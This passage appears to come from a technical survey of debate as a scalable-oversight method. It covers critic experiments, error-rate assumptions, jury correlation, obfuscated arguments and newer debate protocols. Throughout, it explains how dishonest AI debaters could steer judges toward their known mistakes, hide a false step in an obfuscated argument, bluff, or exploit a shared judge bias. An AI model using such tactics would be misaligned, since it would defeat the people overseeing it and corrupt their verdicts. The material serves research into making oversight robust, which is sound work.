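Debate can also help without training the debaters, by giving the judge more information for labelling answers. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic that could agree or disagree also commented. A weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong. The last column shows how much the critic improved the labels compared with open consultancy. It uses macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.

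| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

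The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and were about as likely as before to reject right ones. This improvement is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

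Elasky and colleagues conclude that two conditions have to hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which doesn't follow from being better at solving problems. The judge must also treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked solutions much less often after the critic responded and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Because both conditions failed together and there were only five pairs, the study can't show which matters more.

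Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no benefit from a reply when the judge was at full strength. A developer labelling answers could therefore often save money by using a single critique and keep rebuttals for training with a weak judge, where debaters have learned to bluff.

### Knowledge that nobody can put into an argument

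In these experiments, the judge had access to the evidence. A false step in a proof is on the page, and a critic can show that a program fails by naming an input that breaks it. In the SmartVault, the evidence may exist only in the predictor's internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues argue that debate and amplification would not guarantee an honest reporter even if they worked as well as anyone hopes.

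Training can give a model knowledge that people would need far more computation to reach through hypotheses and experiments, even with AI help. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does may take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. A developer with enough computation for the predictor may not have enough for the explanatory model, and the judge would have to assess the predictor's claims without explanations. Christiano and colleagues are looking for methods that work even in the worst case, and don't say that every powerful model will pose this problem.

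Kenton and colleagues found a milder version of the gap in a test. They used the answer key to train Bob to say whether Alice's solutions were correct, and he became good at it. They then rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. The problems were mathematical, so a valid argument existed for every true verdict. But if Bob knows that someone has tampered with the camera and can't explain how he knows, the judge has only his word against Alice's.

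## Few enough errors, on the questions that are actually asked

Even a fair, attentive and well-informed judge will get some questions wrong, so the safety argument has to leave room for mistakes. One way is to require that M(H) give true answers whatever mistakes H makes. Whenever H is systematically wrong about something, M would then have to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers this too much to ask of M and proposes a weaker assumption about people instead. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions and ε a small number. Then

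$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ, and that nobody knows which ones. The mistakes may be systematic. Someone who is always wrong about one kind of question and right about everything else satisfies the assumption with ε = 1% if that kind makes up at most 1% of μ. Irving leaves out mistakes on questions that developers already know H gets wrong, hoping that developers can deal with those by other means.

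### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

Irving builds the assumption into the rules of a debate. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it isn't. Bob also chooses a set of questions, R, whose measure under μ is at most ε. Whenever the debate uses H's answer to a question in R, Bob may replace that answer with any he likes.

Bob could choose the set of questions that H gets wrong. By assumption this set is small enough, so he can replace every wrong answer with the right one and defeat a false claim that relied on H's mistakes. But he may also choose a different set and replace right answers with wrong ones. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can therefore win only if her argument survives every set of errors that the rule allows.

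The prime-counting debate is about the primes below 2<sup>40</sup>, of which there are about 41 billion. If μ gives every number the same weight and ε is 1%, Bob may overwrite about 11 billion answers. Alice can win by claiming that there are at least 30 billion primes, since that remains true even if Bob uses his whole allowance to relabel primes as non-primes. She couldn't win by stating the exact total, because Bob could make it wrong by changing one answer.

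Bob can't simply write R down. For numbers up to 2<sup>40</sup> it would take a trillion yes-or-no entries, and for questions a paragraph long no computer could store it. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, in place of the list:

1. The developer shows Bob the question under debate and saves a snapshot of his internal state.
2. The developer draws questions from μ, asks Cliff whether he would reject each one, and checks that he doesn't reject too many.
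3. Alice and Bob debate, both able to predict what Cliff will reject.
4. When the debate reaches a question for H, the developer asks Cliff about it. If Cliff rejects it, Bob supplies the answer.

The developer restores Cliff to the snapshot after every question, so his choices can't depend on how the debate has gone since. Step 2 takes no human time, but it requires many sampled questions when ε is small. If ε is one in a million, then even if Cliff rejected nothing, he would have to answer about three million of them before the developer could be 95% confident that he stays within the limit.

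Irving does not present this as a finished protocol. Cliff has to work out in advance which answers to overwrite across a huge tree of possible arguments, and this could be very hard. Bob might instead decide as the debate moves down the tree, but the same question to H can come up in different branches, so he can't simply divide his allowance among them. It is also unclear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob can then use only sets he can describe efficiently, such as all questions about tram maintenance, and people's real mistakes may not follow such a simple rule. Irving expected researchers could still prove something meaningful in this case, but was not confident.

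### How debaters change the questions

The assumption means little until we specify μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that reach the judge once debaters have learned to play well. Let μ be the distribution of the first kind and η the distribution of the second. Most tests of human judgement measure errors under something like μ, but training depends on how often the judge is wrong under η.

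A simple bound connects them. Let E be the set of questions that H gets wrong, so that μ(E) ≤ ε, and suppose that no question is more than c times as likely in a debate as it normally is, so that η(x) ≤ c·μ(x). Then

$$\eta(E)=\sum_{x\in E}\eta(x)\;\le\; c\sum_{x\in E}\mu(x)\;\le\; c\,\varepsilon$$

If ε is 1% and c is 10, the judge is wrong on at most 10% of the questions in debates. If c is 100, the bound is 100%, which is no guarantee. A concentration of 100 is about 6.6 bits of selection, and Christiano's complexity measure is also in bits.

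A debater can achieve this much selection by thinking of a hundred ordinary questions and raising the one that suits it best. If the judge gets 1% of such questions wrong and the debater can recognise which ones, the chance that the hundred include at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%.

| Ordinary questions the debater chooses from | Bits of selection | Bound on the judge's error rate | Error rate if the debater recognises every mistake |
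|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 4.9 | 30% | 26% |
| 100 | 6.6 | none | 63% |
| 300 | 8.2 | none | 95% |

Debates can involve far more selection than this. The prime-counting debate halves the range forty times, which amounts to 40 bits of selection. Suppose that, out of a trillion numbers, H misjudges only one, a composite that H takes for a prime. Alice can announce a total that is one too high and add one to the subtotal of every range that contains that number. Bob follows the false subtotals down to it, as an honest opponent should, and H then sides with Alice because of that single error.

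The bound describes the worst case. If the debaters choose questions for reasons unrelated to the judge's mistakes, the error rate stays at 1% however large c is. An honest debater also has a reason to choose questions that the judge gets right. How far η shifts towards questions the judge gets wrong therefore depends on which side has more control over the choice of questions.

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training continued, even with a critic. A weakened judge that also read Alice's reply started out less accurate than the normal judge with only a critique, and got worse at about the same rate. The judges themselves were fixed, so the decline must have come from changes in what they were given to read. These judges were language models, and the rate of decline may be different for people.

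Developers can always observe η by running the trained debaters. They can collect the questions that debates reach and have careful experts check the judge's answers. But if they correct the mistakes they find and train again, the debaters may move on to other mistakes the judge makes, so one round of testing isn't enough.

The choice of distribution also matters for the rule about overwriting. If Bob's 1% is measured over ordinary questions, it might include nearly everything that comes up in the debate, and Alice would then lose even when she is right. If it is measured over the questions in debates, Bob's allowance is more reasonable, but it is harder to believe that H is wrong on at most 1% of them, because training rewards debaters for finding the judge's mistakes.

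### Whether anyone can know ε

Commenting on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could measure ε when nobody has the right answers to many of the questions that matter. Irving replied that more expensive methods, such as giving a team of experts plenty of time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. If developers also know μ, which Irving conceded is hard, they can learn something about ε by comparing the judge with such a team.

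This could take a great deal of expert time. To be 95% confident that ε is at most 1%, the developer needs about 300 randomly chosen questions on which the judge makes no mistakes. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take the team 100 hours. But if debates concentrate questions by a factor of 100, ε must be at most 0.01% to keep the judge's error rate in debates at or below 1%. Confirming that would take about 30,000 questions and 10,000 hours. The team also can't detect mistakes it shares with the judge, so the true ε may be higher than the team's estimate.

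Irving's other suggestion was for developers to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, such as safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as possible without stopping progress, but it doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes than ε allows.

Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's rewriting. Suppose H can correctly say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. If μ gives all programs equal weight, the answers that bear on this one are a tiny fraction of the total. Bob can reject all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without H. Dai was unsure how relevant this example was, and asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the question. He does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply covered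 only how to set ε.

The same thing could happen with the city's transit designs. If μ covers everything people ask consultants in a year, questions about trams may well make up less than 1% of it. Bob can then reject every answer about trams, so Alice can't establish anything about what trams cost to run.

We could count only the questions that bear on the claim, but this needs a much stronger assumption about people. If an argument about trams rests on 300 judgements of equal weight, a 1% error limit lets Bob overwrite three of them, and Alice can win if her conclusion holds whichever three he changes. However, H now has to be right on 99% of the questions about trams and 99% of those on every other topic the system will discuss, so a judge who is excellent overall but has a blind spot about trams no longer qualifies.

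Using a single ε also treats the judge's reliability as fixed. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation tends to push their mistakes in a predictable direction. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, likewise lists context-sensitive judgement and limited attention among the main bottlenecks in human supervision. A debater can affect some of these conditions by writing something long or alarming. To allow for this, each question x has to include everything the judge has read in the debate so far. Almost none of those texts occur in ordinary life, so c becomes enormous.

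### Whether more judges help

A developer might hope to reduce ε by replacing one judge with a jury. How much this helps depends on ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. For K judges with error rate ε, the variance of the share who err is, as before,

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,[1+(K-1)\rho]$$

For one judge with ε = 0.2, the variance is 0.16. For five such judges, it is 0.032 if their errors are independent and 0.134 if their errors have correlation ρ = 0.8. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.128.

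Adding judges leaves the average share who err at 20%, but it makes that share vary less from question to question, so fewer questions have a mistaken majority. With five independent judges, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of questions. Correlation reduces this benefit. Suppose that on a random 80% of questions all five judges give the same verdict, which is wrong 20% of the time, and that they err independently on the rest. Then ρ = 0.8, and the majority is wrong on 17% of questions.

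A jury also makes mistakes harder to find for a debater who searches for them. Going from 20% to 5.8% makes mistakes about 3.5 times rarer, so the debater needs another 1.8 bits of selection to find one. Voting helps much more when the judges are better. If each is wrong on 1% of questions, a majority of five independent judges is wrong on about one question in 100,000, so the debater needs another 10 bits. But if ρ is 0.8, the same jury adds only about 0.3 bits.

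Language models used as judges are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. A jury of K judges with average error correlation ρ has the same variance as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

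All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when Kohli gave the methods access to the correct answers.

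Other tests had similar results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries made from a single model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Mixing families did not make errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions that one judging model had confidently got wrong. The median verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

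People seem to be more independent than models. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same tasks. But the test treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct, and the test can't reveal the shared errors that matter most for debate.

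Carro and colleagues describe the theoretical case for juries from *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. A jury of any size doesn't help if its members share a bias, because the majority repeats the error. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater could find, not just typical ones. Carro and colleagues' experimental panels argued over fixed statements, so they couldn't provide that test.

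A developer can also use only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who had read a debate gave correct verdicts 61% of the time. When their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, they were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. Using only confident verdicts could reduce ε on typical questions, but a dishonest debater will then look for questions on which the judge is both sure and wrong. Confidence is also a poor defence if the debater can raise it, as consultants did in the same study without making people more accurate.

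### Checks that the system cannot choose

If the danger is that the system will steer the overseer towards mistakes, the overseer can choose at random what to check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who reviews a single model's claim in this way. Their example is the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. The organiser then draws requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

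The check itself can fail to expose a false claim, or the person can carry it out wrongly, and the analysis bounds these separately. Let q be the highest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. With J requirements, at least one of which the schedule breaks, q = 1 − 1/J. Let r be the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim is certain to fail only when the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the problem, so the chance that it passes is at most

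$$\bar q = 1 - r(1-q)$$

This allows for the possibility that every check the person gets wrong ends in a pass.

The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and the organiser rejects the claim if any check fails. To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, the organiser accepts only if the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises from one check to the next, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds no matter how the model adapts its answers.

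A true claim must also pass every check, and the person could mistakenly reject it at any of them. If the model always answers adequately and there are n checks, the analysis guarantees that a true claim succeeds with probability at least r<sup>n</sup>.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks the person carries out correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
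|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 66 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |

A person who is right 90% of the time is therefore not nearly reliable enough for a long series of weak checks. Smaller checks can help if they are easy enough. Zhang and colleagues give an example of multiplying two tables of numbers. Under their assumed figures for difficulty, five small random checks meet both error targets, while redoing the whole calculation with the same total effort does not.

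This approach doesn't need a distribution of normal questions, because the organiser's random draws supply the probabilities. The model can't concentrate the checks on requirements that the organiser misjudges. The organiser can still follow up on something suspicious, as long as each round has a fixed chance of using a random check instead. If that chance is one half, each pass provides about half as much evidence.

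However, r is more demanding than ε because it has to hold for every answer the model might give, including one written to confuse the organiser, whereas ε is an average over questions. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate r for real people. In their simulations, a second language model did the checking. The method also requires a complete list of things to check, each with a definite answer. Such a list exists for a conference schedule but not for most questions about transit policy.

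Random checks also lose most of debate's efficiency. If Alice's count of the primes gets one number in a trillion wrong, an organiser who never makes mistakes would need more than three trillion random checks to reach a score of 20. Bob can lead the judge to that number in forty rounds, but only if the debaters choose which question the judge answers.

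## Arguments that survive some wrong judgements

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could lead the judge to one false number among a trillion because he knew where it was. If he knows only that Alice's total is wrong, he has to guess which half to challenge at each step. His chance of reaching the false number after forty guesses is about one in a trillion, so even a perfect judge might never see the mistake.

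How much Hugh's wrong judgements matter depends on how the argument is structured. Suppose a conclusion about the city's trams holds only if all 100 steps of an argument are right. If Hugh judges each step correctly 99% of the time and his errors are independent, he judges all 100 correctly only 37% of the time. A dishonest debater also needs to hide only one false step. If the conclusion instead needs most of 100 pieces of evidence to hold up, a few mistakes by Hugh usually won't change it. A dishonest debater would have to lie about many pieces to change it, which makes the lie easier to find.

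### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They had already found rules against several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguous wording. But a dishonest debater could still often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

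Their simplest example concerns a huge number that is very hard to factor. Alice claims it has no prime factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob can run a quick test showing that factors exist, so he knows one of her two claims is false. To tell which, he would need to know roughly where the factors are, which nobody can work out in a reasonable time. Alice can keep splitting the ranges, and nearly every range she names will contain no factor.

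Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than checking his test. But they also give a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, whether A is true or false. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Unless Bob can work out whether the statements she picked are true, he can only guess which claim is the false one.

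Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. In the physics debates, they were also long, and an error in any of many steps could undermine them. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final question, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. A judge who is wrong about 1% of such questions would object to about ten claims in a flawless argument of 1,024 claims, and to about eleven if one of the claims were false.

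Bob could try to convince the judge that Alice's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes doubted this would always work, because an expert's reasons may come from experience. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. This limit also applies to the very low counts in *Debate is efficient with your time*, which assume that an honest Bob always finds the faulty gate. It is less clear how often the problem would arise in practice. In 2025, Barnes thought it possible that the recipe fails for many real questions, or that the honest debaters in the physics experiments should have relied more on independent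 lines of evidence. Irving replied that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply, used in the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is to make Alice write down every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. Bob then points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge considers only that step. Bob can find a false step by reading the argument, so Alice can't hide one behind a problem that he would need far more computing power to solve.

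The protocol also allows for judges who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because she thinks it is clearly flawed. She has to state what share of people would agree with her, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, the developer asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her figure.

Small errors in these shares can add up over a long argument, so the theory requires a limit on their effect. If the judge's probability of saying yes to each question changes by at most δ, the probability that the whole argument ends in a yes must change by less than Kδ, for some number K. In an argument of T steps, K can be as large as roughly T, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K². For a fixed K, that number doesn't depend on the argument's length, but even with K = 1, the formula in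 the proof requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, but the formula shows that a fragile argument, meaning one with a large K, needs many more human judgements even when the debaters have written everything down.

The main weakness is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have a short way of reaching an answer but be unable to write out the reasoning in human-readable form because it would be too long. An AI that writes code, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The protocol assumes that a patient person could have checked every step and that someone has the resources to write all the steps down.

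### Letting Bob be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced in 2025, goes back to exploring only part of the argument, but changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
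4. They repeat this on the subclaim she picked. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question.

Alice gains when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she named, either because they contradict his earlier estimates or because the judge disagrees with them. Suppose she offers 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. She can gain from an obfuscated argument only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

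But Bob can also say this about an honest argument. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can falsely insist that one is wrong and that he can't tell which. Each of his probabilities is again off by only one percentage point, yet together they imply that a true conclusion is false. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, so it rejects both arguments.

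To win, an honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed, in any combination. An argument is ρ-stable if

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims has ρ = 100, since a 1% doubt about each can overturn it. An argument with plenty of spare evidence might have a ρ of 3 or 4. The guarantee against false arguments doesn't depend on stability, so a lack of stable arguments makes the system less useful but doesn't reward it for lying.

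An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

The corrected guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may get away with lying about a particular one. It also assumes that Bob has roughly the same knowledge and skill as Alice. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims but about 10<sup>89</sup> for 99, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims at a time.

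Barnes objected that the protocol doesn't solve the cases that motivated it, because some of what a model learns may have no supporting argument that is both stable and reasonably short. One suggested example is a translation by a model that learned to translate without seeing translated texts. Mathematical proofs also usually depend on every step being right, although a computer can often check the steps. One suggestion in the 2026 version is to have debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a proof-checking language, and argue only about the rest.

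Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with this protocol on questions about long stories. The debaters settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. However, both debaters were copies of a model with only about a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The prover was also scheduled for only about 20 updates in a full run. The experiment shows the protocol is hard to put into practice, but it's weak evidence about how larger models would behave.

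### Checking a claim about 99 papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that two-thirds of them, or 66, meet this test. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17, about a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one of her 66 at random, the chance that she misreported it is at least 17 in 66, slightly more than 1 in 4. Eleven such picks would catch her about 96% of the time.

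Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. Misreporting a single paper could be enough to create a false majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure, so under the new rules he can object that the argument is too sensitive. So if Alice is lying, she must either claim a narrow majority and lose immediately, or claim a wide one and misreport many papers.

The same reasoning works for arguments that don't use a majority vote. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Using weights that sum to ρ, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers together weigh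 at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need any idea which are false.

This ρ measures the same thing as the corrected definition of stability. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

If the argument has several levels, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at each one. With d levels, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, so the developer needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> debates, each ending in one judgement. Checking the whole tree would take q<sup>d</sup> judgements. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, that is 64 compared with 970,299. The saving depends heavily on how much evidence Alice has to spare:

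| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest she misreported if it is false | ρ | ρ³, for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

Running 64 debates doesn't guarantee that Bob catches a lie. If he has a 1 in 64 chance of catching one in each debate, the developer needs about 190 debates for a 95% chance that he catches at least one.

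An honest Alice always wins if she can find a stable argument and answer every subclaim correctly. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question, and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. This should make training easier, though Li and colleagues haven't tested the protocol with real models.

The theory assumes the judge answers the final question correctly, but real judges sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a judge errs at random on 5% of final questions. An honest Alice then loses 5% of her debates, while a liar whom Bob corners once in 64 debates loses about 6.4%. It would take roughly 3,000 debates to tell the two apart. The developer could have seven people judge each final question and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 5,000 questions, and an honest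 Alice has about a 96% chance of winning all 190 debates.

### Doing without a second debater

If a false conclusion requires many false answers, the developer may not need Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a single AI system that carries out a long calculation using answers from a human judge. They call the calculation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. The system reports all the answers it relied on, and the developer checks some at random.

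If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the reported answers must be wrong. With ε = 1%, about 300 random checks find a wrong answer 95% of the time, however long the calculation is. The system must also prove that it combined the answers correctly. Cryptographers have efficient ways to check calculations that involve no human judgement, and Chen and colleagues adapt these to the rest of the work.

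They think it is natural to require robustness, since a result that depends on every answer from an error-prone person being right isn't very meaningful. They also suggest creating robustness by rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people. This resembles Irving's rule that lets Bob overwrite a small share of the judge's answers, but here the extra evidence also makes lies easy to find.

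*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the checking needed by returning the AI system to a saved state before each question, as Irving's proposal does with Cliff. In a test on calculations with up to 67 million calls to a judge, the checker needed a median of about 76 calls. However, the judge was a small program that recognises handwritten digits, and the checks had to make the chance of accepting a false result less than one in a trillion. To achieve that with 76 simple random checks, a result has to stay correct even if about 30% of the answers are wrong, which is a demanding requirement for an argument about tram maintenance. The method also fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the developer doesn't reset.

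### Why better rules alone won't be enough

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs without knowing more about the judge. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the final questions are all different. Then any method that is usually right needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> human judgements, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument in advance. This count includes judgements Bob predicts for himself, so the result doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge answers few questions but Bob reads everything.

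The proof compares two imaginary judges. Any method that asks only a few questions will rarely ask any from some set of final questions whose answers decide the conclusion. The two judges differ only in their answers to the questions in that set. The method therefore usually gives the same verdict for both judges, and is wrong about one of them. When ρ<sup>d</sup> is 64, a method needs at least 52 judgements to be right at least 90% of the time with either judge.

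The result relies on treating human judgement as a black box, where knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to any other. To do better, researchers would have to use some structure in how people judge. Chen and colleagues show that one question to the judge is enough in an extreme case, where all the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial and are therefore closely related. A database can be put into this form, but there's no reason to think a person's opinions can. Li and colleagues also think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind human judgement.

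Weaker patterns in Hugh's judgements might still be useful. If he rejects one paper because of its survey method, he will probably reject others that use it, so a checker could learn about many of his judgements from one. But if he is wrong about the method, he will probably misjudge those other papers too.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) suggests another way around the limits on efficient checking. The judge attaches a digital signature to each answer, so the AI system can't misreport it. A developer can then check a long argument quickly without an honest opponent or spare evidence. This makes sense when the "judge" is a database or a laboratory instrument. A human judge would still have to answer every question the argument uses and sign each answer, so the method saves time only for the checker.

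### When the judge's mistakes all point the same way

Stability makes Alice's lies about the evidence easier to find and protects the conclusion from Hugh's scattered mistakes. Suppose Hugh reads all 99 papers himself and has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one. He will almost certainly still count a majority if 66 really support the claim, but he will reach the wrong conclusion about 45% of the time if only 50 do.

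Suppose that 66 papers appear to support the claim, but 30 of them rely on the same faulty survey, and Hugh doesn't know enough about surveys to notice. Only 36 papers are sound, so the claim fails its test. Every paper Bob picks looks fine to Hugh, so more checks only confirm Alice's count. The sensitivity is still about 4, because it measures how many judgements must be wrong to change the conclusion, not whether they will be wrong together.

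An argument can seem more stable than it is if its pieces of evidence aren't independent. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), in its summary of the original protocol, says that enough independent evidence can make an argument stable, but asks whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Alice also chooses how to split her claim, so training may teach her to choose evidence that looks varied but depends on the same blind spot.

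The judge must also accept the rule that connects the evidence to the conclusion, in this case that a claim is probably true if most published papers support it. This rule can fail if researchers tend not to publish studies that find no effect, because most published papers may then support a false claim even if Alice reports every one correctly. The whole argument depends on the judge being right about the rule, and adding more papers doesn't protect against a mistake in it.

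Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, asked what happens if people always rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Bob could predict these biased ratings and adopt them as his own estimates, but if they contradicted each other, Alice could win by pointing that out. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem, because it can make even a complete examination of the argument give the wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues likewise list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

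Irving was particularly concerned about safety research. Many organisations plan to automate it and to use methods like debate to check the results. People also tend to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. A case for such a scheme could rest on hundreds of pieces of evidence, have a very low ρ, and still be wrong because the judge gave the hopeful answer whenever the evidence was unclear.

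## Arguing for safety when the judge is known to be flawed

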